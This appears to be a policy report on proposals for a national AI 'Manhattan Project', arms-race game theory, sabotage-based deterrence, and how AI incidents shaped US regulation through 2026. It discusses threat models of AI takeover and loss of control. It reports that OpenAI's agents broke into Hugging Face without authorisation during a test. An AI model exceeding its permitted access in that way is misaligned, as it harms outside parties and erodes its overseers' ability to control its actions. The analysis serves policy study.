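| Secrecy | Near total | Not spelled out | Public project lists, with some classified work |
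| Goal | An atomic bomb | AGI before any rival | Progress on many scientific problems |

The Department of Energy announced the first 278 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026, with about $293 million available. According to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*, universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on making nuclear power plants cheaper and quicker to build. In October, the department added 12 awards worth $159 million for work on subjects including fusion, enzymes, particle accelerators and geothermal energy (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

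The announcement uses "Super Intelligence" for the tools in these projects, but none of the projects it describes is an attempt to build a system far beyond human ability. A foreign official who reads only the headline could easily think that they are.

Part of the Genesis Mission is military. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* reports that the Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration will use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapons components. The nuclear agency also does classified AI development.

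The $5 billion comes from more than 15 agencies and is less than 1% of the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Some of it may not be new money, though Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Japan is also contributing $500 million, according to a UPI report relayed in CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*.

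A year after its launch, Genesis had government funding and shared computing, but no plan to build AGI before anyone else. It may still speed up frontier AI a little by giving developers customers, data and scientific problems to train on. The government's main agreement with the leading companies, a voluntary accord signed in September 2026, covered internal controls and outside audits but left the companies in charge of their own models.

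### Why some people want a national project

Supporters worry first about theft. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, gets the result of a very expensive training run almost for free. Security specialists rate AI developers on a five-level scale, where level five means being able to stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that most observers place the companies at level two or three. Supporters expect a government project to provide guarded sites, vetted staff and counter-intelligence, which companies avoid because they cost money and slow work down. They argue that without this protection, American spending also speeds up China's progress.

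They also want a lead large enough to leave time for safety work. If the United States were two years ahead, it could stop for six months to fix a dangerous model and still be first. Aschenbrenner wanted the option to "cash in" parts of a lead during the most dangerous period, and he hoped Washington could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Fist, Khan and colleagues make a milder version of the argument in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, without proposing a Manhattan Project. They want to extend the American lead because it would give more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations.

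A single project could also end the race between American companies. One director, answering to the president and Congress, could order a pause that no company would risk alone. Merging the companies would help less if it left two bitterly hostile national projects, because in Armstrong's model greater hostility can cancel most of the benefit of having fewer competitors.

The last argument for a project is that a dictatorship might otherwise win the race. A dictatorship with superintelligence might watch and coerce its people so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove it, and then impose its rule on other countries. Someone who holds this view can admit that an American project would be dangerous and still want one, because they think a Chinese victory would be worse.

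### The case against, one assumption at a time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the case for racing rests on four assumptions: AGI is achievable soon, it would give its owner a decisive advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some rival is racing or likely to race. They argue that racing would be a mistake even if all four were true, then question the second and fourth.

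They use a game in which two countries each either race or hold back. The table lists their four versions of the game, with the value of each outcome to one country.

| Version of the argument | Both hold back | This country races alone | Both race | This country holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
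| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After allowing for cooperation or deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2, when each would have gotten 3 if neither had raced.

In the second version, a race is worth less because it increases several separate dangers. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could take over. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power, or a rival could start a war to stop the project. Rapid change could also break down social institutions, or people could gradually hand over control to AI systems without meaning to. Solving the technical problem of misalignment removes only the first danger. Reducing the others requires laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take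 time that a race would not allow.

Racing also weakens technical safety work. It leaves less time for that work, and it makes tests for dangerous behaviour less useful because a developer committed to being first may not stop after a bad result.

The third version is that the winner of a race may gain less than supporters of racing expect. They often imagine that the first country past some threshold will control everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance may instead require a large gap in capability, with one side at, say, level 30 and the other at level 15. Such a gap would be hard to keep if competitors can copy, steal or sabotage the leader's work. Supporters want a national project to fix weak security, but for now that weakness is also a reason to doubt that anyone can hold a large lead.

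They conclude that racing no longer dominates, meaning it is no longer always the better choice. This is true only in the strict sense that racing and holding back sometimes tie. In the third version, a country gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and it still does better by racing if its rival races, so racing never does worse. Their case depends on the fourth version, where mutual restraint becomes the best outcome for both sides because agreements or deterrence reduce the danger.

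The fourth version is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above one in three. If racing alone were worth 4.5 instead of 3, the chance would have to be above two in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, so neither cutoff is an estimate. Still, the comparison shows that the decision depends heavily on how tempting it is to race alone and how much each country trusts the other.

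Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest in a footnote that the worst results of a race, such as human extinction, may be much worse than losing to a rival. If the value of both countries racing falls to −1 in the final version, holding back is better whatever the rival does. Much of the argument about a Manhattan Project is about how a dictatorship's victory compares with a disaster for everyone.

### Whether a state can win safely

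Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a Manhattan Project are reasons against it. These assumptions are that superintelligence would let one country defeat any other, and that governments act rationally to survive and know what is at stake. If they hold, a country that races has to get past three dangers in turn.

The first is war. China and Russia rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If an American system could make those weapons useless, both would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman see only three exceptions. The rivals might not understand the project's importance, but the case for racing depends on the assumption that they do. The United States might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely at the necessary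 scale. Or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves, in which case an American victory is far from certain.

The second danger is losing control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to catch up, and that speed would leave its makers little time to learn to control it.

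The third danger arises if the makers do keep control. Whoever commands a system that can overpower other countries could also use it to overpower courts, legislatures and voters at home. If the project were secret and rushed, the public would have little say over who controlled the system, which weakens the claim that a single project would be accountable. The original Manhattan Project answered to very few people, and Harry Truman received his first full briefing on it only after he became president.

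The argument is strongest against people who accept both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to strengthen armies gradually can reject the first assumption and most of the conclusion, but then has much less reason to want a crash programme.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, divide the dangers differently, into losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. Two of them also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the paper isn't independent support for it, but it examines some points more closely. They say war could start even without a planned attack. Governments would struggle to compare their strength because they can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two countries could each enter a crisis expecting to win. Pressure to decide faster could also lead a weaker nuclear power to let software make launch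 decisions. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two powers already risk a conflict.

They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that anyone would attack to stop an AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think an attack becomes more likely if a rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself.

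Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's plan for using a lead. He assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then persuade, intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. He also assumes that the government would use its lead to make AI safer. Otherwise the lead would only bring dangerous systems sooner, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would use it for safety.

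### Deterring a project instead of starting one

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, writing that the project's typical outcome would be "extreme escalation". Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt led the 2018 commission, and Alexandr Wang was then at Scale AI and later moved to Meta.

Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals disable the project. They would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. Each government knows its own project would be vulnerable, so none makes the attempt.

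Hendrycks and Katzke therefore make much the same prediction, that states will attack a rival's bid for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman see such attacks as a danger of racing, while Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of attack alone will prevent the race.

The main objection to MAIM is that rivals may not know when to act. It threatens a response to research progress, which is hard to see and even harder to interpret, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack, which is hard to miss. Two governments would need roughly the same idea of which projects are too dangerous, and each would have to believe that the other would act on it. A state that wrongly thinks its rival is about to succeed could bomb a data centre that was being used for something else.

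Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage may not work for long. Even in wars between countries with strong hackers, cyberattacks have seldom done severe damage to a chosen target. Better security would make both hacking and covert sabotage harder, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. The security that supporters of a national project want could therefore make deterrence more dangerous. Sabotaging one data centre also wouldn't stop improvements in algorithms and chips, which in time would let a country train the same system with less equipment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think a period of deterrence might be useful if it allowed time for an agreement, but they are undecided about recommending it.

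### What the atomic bomb project shows

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis reasonably feared a German bomb. But in 1942 German officials decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and kept their programme small. American investigators found documents in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because its purpose had gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bombs on Japan three months after Germany surrendered.

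This history supports opponents of a new project. A government can spend years racing a rival that is barely competing, and a project that has gathered people and money may continue after its original reason disappears. Supporters can fairly reply that nobody in 1942 could safely have assumed that Germany would give up.

The Soviet Union was the rival that caught up. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin about it, so the secrecy itself was a clue. Spies at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs, supplied details of the design. Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet programme after Hiroshima demonstrated the bomb's power, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date. Supporters of a Manhattan Project for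 AI can cite the spying as a reason for tighter security, while Stalin's reaction gives opponents evidence that winning one race started another.

The four-year American monopoly on atomic weapons did not produce the kind of safety agreement that Aschenbrenner hoped a lead in AI would bring. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The leading AI developers are months ahead of their Chinese rivals, although Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give far more leverage than a few early atomic bombs did.

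AI development differs from the Manhattan Project in several ways, and Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. The bomb was a single device that either exploded or didn't, whereas AI has no agreed finishing line. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them endlessly. The wartime government started with no commercial rivals, and most of the relevant physicists were willing to work for it. Today companies employ the researchers, own the chips and sell their models to the public. An AI system might also choose to act against its owners, which a bomb can't do.

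The Cold War may be a more useful precedent for AI than the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither side wanted the other to have an accident. They suggest sharing methods for controlling AI in the same way.

### Where the sides disagree

Supporters and critics of a national project both need to know how decisive a lead in AI would be. If a small lead would be decisive, countries would have the strongest reason to race, but their rivals would also have the strongest reason to attack. If only a huge lead matters, a national project might run for years without gaining one. Supporters need a lead big enough to protect the country or leave time for safety work, but not one that frightens China into a desperate response. An intelligence explosion,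 in which AI rapidly improves itself, could turn a few months' lead into a huge one, but it would also make losing control of AI more likely.

They also disagree about whether rivals can monitor each other. Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would be separate from civilian AI and the wider economy. This looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to banks and programmers and use the same models to help build the next ones. Inspectors would have to judge what happens inside ordinary commercial data centres. Satellites can still see the sites that house the many chips needed for large training runs, but algorithmic progress will make this evidence less reliable. Fist and colleagues want the government to speed up the development of verification technology, which suggests they don't think it is ready.

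There is least evidence on whether a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke the race it is supposed to win. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China's government is racing to superintelligence, but think it may start if the American talk of a race takes hold. This hasn't been tested directly, because the US has never had a crash AI project for China to react to. The reaction of US allies to a recent shutdown is a partial test. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, reports fear and alienation among allied countries, which also lost access. He argues that if frontier AI is decisive and Washington is unreliable, any reasonable country will conclude that it needs its own system. By that argument, the shutdown gave allies a new reason to join the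 race.

A government could adopt one part of a Manhattan Project, paying for much stronger security at AI companies, without promising to build superintelligence before anyone else. This would address supporters' concern about theft and alarm China less than a declared race would. But Chinese officials still wouldn't know what was happening inside the guarded laboratories unless Washington let them check.

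## Do visible capabilities also speed public concern and regulation?

Impressive AI can frighten a country's own citizens as well as its rivals, and that fear has led to some rules. Americans' concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT's launch, and China, the European Union and three American states have since passed binding rules for companies that make large models. The US federal government, which has authority over most frontier developers, has no such law. President Joe Biden's main order on AI safety lasted less than fifteen months, and Donald Trump's administration has responded to the alarm over AI in 2026 mostly with voluntary agreements.

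### Public opinion before and after ChatGPT

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who chose each answer.

| Survey | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 18 | 45 |
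| December 2022 | 38 | 15 | 46 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 10 | 36 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 11 | 38 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 10 | 38 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 9 | 37 |

The December 2022 survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's launch, before most people had tried it, and concern was almost the same as a year earlier. By the next summer, concern had risen 14 points. Such a large jump after a flat year is good evidence that the events of early 2023 changed opinion. It doesn't isolate ChatGPT's effect, because in the same months OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious, and well-known scientists began warning the public.

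Concern has hardly changed since then, although AI has improved greatly. Among people over 30, concern rose mainly in the first two years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It is still growing among younger adults, 55% of whom are now more concerned than excited about AI.

The question covers AI in daily life, so it can't show how many people fear a catastrophe. Many are worried about work, and in 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. The question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and chose a candidate because of AI in 2026 would have given the same answer both times.

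Other polls suggest that voters now care a good deal about AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll at the November midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so some of this concern is probably about electricity and land. If so, part of the pressure for regulation comes from the spending boom, and would be weaker if AI demonstrations had attracted less money.

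### How much of the 2023 regulation was already coming?

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed it, as did Elon Musk, who launched xAI that July. No leading developer announced a pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

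Britain changed course most visibly. In late March 2023 the government published plans for light regulation, with no new law at first. Ten weeks later Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety. He held it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Nothing in Britain's earlier plans pointed to such a meeting, so the summit is the clearest case of that year's excitement and warnings leading to a new measure.

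Two days before the summit, Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). American officials had been working on AI rules before ChatGPT. The White House published a non-binding "AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and Congress had already ordered a federal guide to managing AI risk. Those efforts covered issues such as discrimination and privacy. Biden's order added a requirement to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of safety tests. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any known model had used at the time.

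The EU's AI Act was much further along. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, with nothing specific on general-purpose models. National governments began drafting provisions on those models later that year. They settled the text of their position before ChatGPT came out and agreed it on 6 December 2022. It would have applied some of the Act's stricter duties to general-purpose models, with the details to follow.

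ChatGPT did influence the EU rules that followed. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for large models, and the final deal that December required developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce large-scale risks. France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace binding rules on such models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral, which was founded after ChatGPT's release. Excitement about ChatGPT had therefore helped to produce both the rules and a company whose interests were a reason to oppose them.

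China's 2023 rules on generative AI also built on regulation from before ChatGPT, which helps to explain how quickly they came.

### What lasted through 2024 and 2025

California's legislature tried to go further than Biden in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers of these models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue the developers over mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it.

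Exactly one year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It has no shutdown requirement and no new liability for disasters. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois now has a frontier safety law too.

Federal policy reversed faster. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, at a Paris summit meant to continue Bletchley's work, Vice-President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. The White House's July plan for winning the AI race made faster innovation the first of its three pillars, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

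Support for regulation persisted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump revived the idea in December by ordering agencies to challenge "onerous" state laws and consider withholding federal money from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that he justified the order by the need to keep pace with China. Governors of both parties objected, and the effort had stalled by summer 2026.

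### Washington's response to Mythos

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected companies. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. That same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the most important US banks to an urgent meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that most of the chief executives were already in Washington for other meetings, so this one was easier to arrange than it seems. Canada's central bank held a similar meeting.

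Banks feared an outage that would stop them sending money, and *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traces part of Bessent's interest to that danger. In early May, Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, publicly compared a possible clearance system to government approval of medicines (National Law Review, *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). Companies would have needed permission to release certain models under such a system.

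Trump then scaled back the plan. A May draft asked for 90 days to review new models. He was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it that day, saying he disliked parts of it and did not want to weaken the United States against China, according to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*. The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days and makes participation voluntary. AI companies had argued for a shorter review because models were developing so rapidly, according to Gold (2026), *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*.

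The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify. It also rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence. Officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that outsiders could not see its standards. Companies need not publish their results or say whether they took part. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the White House also decided not to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. That leaves out many of the leading Chinese systems.

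Even so, this was more oversight than the administration had wanted a year earlier, and it could build on an existing testing office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration had created the office in the same week as its own order, and it had survived under a new name. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the office examine their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them before Trump signed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. On the day of the signing, OpenAI went further than the government and asked for mandatory tests, which would also burden smaller competitors.

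### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. Members of Congress introduced two AI bills on 23 July. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep a way to shut their systems down. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains.

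The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published on 4 June, although its timing makes it look like a reaction to the break-in. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act did cite the break-in when they announced the bill in September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) also discusses the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies in the context of the break-in, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident.

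In early September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Anthropic reported attempts to use its models in research that could help build biological weapons, and the heads of the leading companies called for slower progress. Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax" on 14 September, but on 29 September he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is not enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

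The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. Companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Binding federal law has moved more slowly. The House Science Committee passed eleven bills from the June package in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The safety provisions are in the FRONTIER Act, which went to a different committee. The June draft would have required companies with over $500 million in revenue to hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).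 The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, cyberattacks or harmful autonomous action. California's law uses the same thresholds. These are far below a global catastrophe, so the duties would apply well before a model could cause one.

The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. Saxena's reporting suggests this would displace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. A weak federal law on those terms could leave less regulation than no federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only less strict state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would also require disclosures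 and audits when AI systems help to build their successors.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To pass an AI law, they still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. An override would take the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. AP reported in early December that lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a bill, or on whether federal rules should replace state ones.

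### Capabilities, incidents and lawmakers

The break-in was the nearest thing yet to the "fire alarm" that Scott Alexander described in 2023, and it led lawmakers to propose controls on the models themselves. Its influence is clearest in the accord, whose first layer includes stopping models from hacking or accessing computer systems in unintended ways. In November more than two dozen House members formed a group that plans to examine future AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, lists the break-in first among three causes of the shift in public opinion. The others are more tangible misuse by people and the gradual effect of warnings and daily use.

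Mythos led to quicker action by the executive branch. Officials could see that banks might suffer, and the government already had departments responsible for protecting them. Mythos hadn't harmed anyone when Bessent and Powell acted, so governments don't always wait for an accident. But the response mostly involved defending computer systems against people using AI, and it required very little of the companies that train the models.

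Neither the capability alarms nor the break-in can be called the main reason members of Congress acted. Their most substantial bill existed before the break-in, and by the time most of them spoke up, they had also heard from researchers, company heads and voters. The capability alarms seem to have affected officials with specific responsibilities faster, while the break-in made loss of control a normal subject for legislation. Neither had led to a binding federal rule by early December.

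### Weeks for money, years for law

The table counts from each event to the first reactions and to binding rules, measured to 4 December 2026 where no rule exists.

| Event | Companies and investors | First official reactions | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google's emergency in 3 weeks; rival chatbots in 10 | Chinese draft rules in 19 weeks | China, 37 weeks; US order, 48 weeks, later revoked; EU, 32 months; California, 37 months |
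| Mythos, April 2026 | Hard to measure | Bank meeting within days; voluntary US order in 8 weeks | No federal rule after 34 weeks |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | No obvious retreat | Bills in 2 weeks; voluntary accord in 11 | No federal rule after 21 weeks |
| Company heads' calls for a slowdown, September 2026 | AI shares fell within days | Trump's rejection in 2 days; voluntary accord in 17 | No federal rule after 12 weeks |

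Investors' reaction to Mythos is hard to measure because Anthropic was not yet listed and few customers could buy the model. Martin notes that two months after the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic were both still preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion, though Sam Altman had said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. Investors reacted much faster to the prospect of slower progress than to evidence that a company had lost control of its agents.

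An early reaction can be small, and total private investment in AI did not pass its 2021 level until 2024. But money had already shifted towards generative AI in 2023, when the only binding measures written for such systems were China's rules and Biden's new reporting duty. Investment also has longer-lasting effects, since Trump could cancel Biden's order in a day but the data centres that investors paid for are still there.

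Officials have become faster, however. China took 19 weeks to draft its response to ChatGPT, and the United States took 48 weeks to issue its order. Bessent met the banks within days of the Mythos announcement. By then governments had testing offices, contacts at the companies and a few people who understood the subject. California's law and the EU's duties for large models were already in force when the break-in happened. The earlier wave of concern produced all of this, wholly or partly, and much of it would not have existed if people had first noticed AI in 2026.

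### Did ChatGPT prove the pessimists wrong?

In 2023, people worried about AI were already arguing over whether visible capabilities speed concern and regulation. Some had long expected governments to ignore the danger until it was too late. One participant in an online debate, who worked at OpenAI and acknowledged the conflict of interest, said ChatGPT had shown that this expectation was far too gloomy. He argued that people take the risk seriously in proportion to how seriously they take AGI. Hinton and Bengio had both become more worried once they believed AGI might be near, so he thought the new interest in regulation could not have come before ChatGPT. He also thought safety researchers had been wrong to oppose OpenAI's policy of releasing models gradually.

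A former pessimist conceded that events had alarmed far more people than he had expected. He still thought governments might do something actively harmful, and said his earlier doubts had come from not knowing any policy that would help.

Others accepted that ChatGPT had raised awareness but thought its release did more harm than good, because it also brought hype and money, most of which went towards more capable AI. They said safety researchers had gained little, since they could already study OpenAI's earlier models. Defenders replied that the hype was a large part of what made people worry, so ChatGPT could not have raised concern without it. They also thought the rush into AI was inevitable, and preferred it to happen while there was still time to restrain it. When someone suggested that OpenAI should have held ChatGPT back until GPT-4 was ready, another participant pointed out that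 this would have delayed public concern by just as long.

The pessimists were wrong to doubt that governments would react at all. Whether the reaction justified the downsides is harder to judge, and later evidence partly supports each side. Critics can point to polls in which concern rose once and then stayed level while private investment in generative AI kept growing rapidly. If later products had raised public concern at the 2023 rate, the Pew figures should have kept climbing. Defenders can answer that voters came to care more about the issue even if the share who were concerned did not grow, and that the state and European laws outlasted the change of president.

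Mythos weakens the claim that AI draws attention only through products everyone can use. Officials acted on a model the public had never used, because Anthropic's account of it persuaded them. But Anthropic was by then one of the most valuable start-ups in the world. It is hard to imagine a Treasury secretary calling in the country's biggest banks over a small laboratory's unreleased model in 2021. The boom that followed ChatGPT is a large part of the reason one called them in over Mythos in 2026.

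## Are the most visible capabilities the dangerous ones?

ChatGPT drew public attention in 2022 because it talked fluently, and Mythos did in 2026 because it could reportedly break into software. Break-ins might contribute to a catastrophe, but fluent talk could hardly cause one by itself. Helping someone make a biological weapon could do even more harm, but most people never see an AI system do it. The attention a capability gets is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Even so, a harmless product can raise the risk if the money it attracts pays for training that improves every ability, including the dangerous ones.

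### Sorting abilities by visibility and danger

In the table, a visible ability is a salient one, and a dangerous ability is one that could contribute directly to a catastrophe.

| | Mostly harmless in itself | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Fluent chat, image generation, mathematical proofs | Finding and exploiting flaws in software (since 2026) |
| Hard to see | Finding a passage in a very long document, following complicated instructions exactly | Help with biological weapons, recognising a test, automating AI research inside a company |

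Image generators can produce fake or abusive pictures, but the harm from these and from chatbots falls far short of a catastrophe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. A mathematical proof hurts nobody, but a system that can produce one like this may be good at much else, so the table rates the ability and not the system.

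Software exploitation is a dangerous ability for two reasons. Experts fear that hackers could use the most advanced models against banks, hospitals and government systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's agents also used this skill to break into Hugging Face, so it could help an AI system escape its developer's control. Restricting access to the best models does not contain the ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates.

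Most people will never see an AI system help with a biological weapon, because public chatbots refuse such requests and a non-specialist could not tell a working method from a useless one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

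Attempts at misuse can also escape a developer's notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the exchanges took place over eleven months. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap when it gave itself a better safety verdict in February. This doesn't mean that any contractor asked for a weapon.

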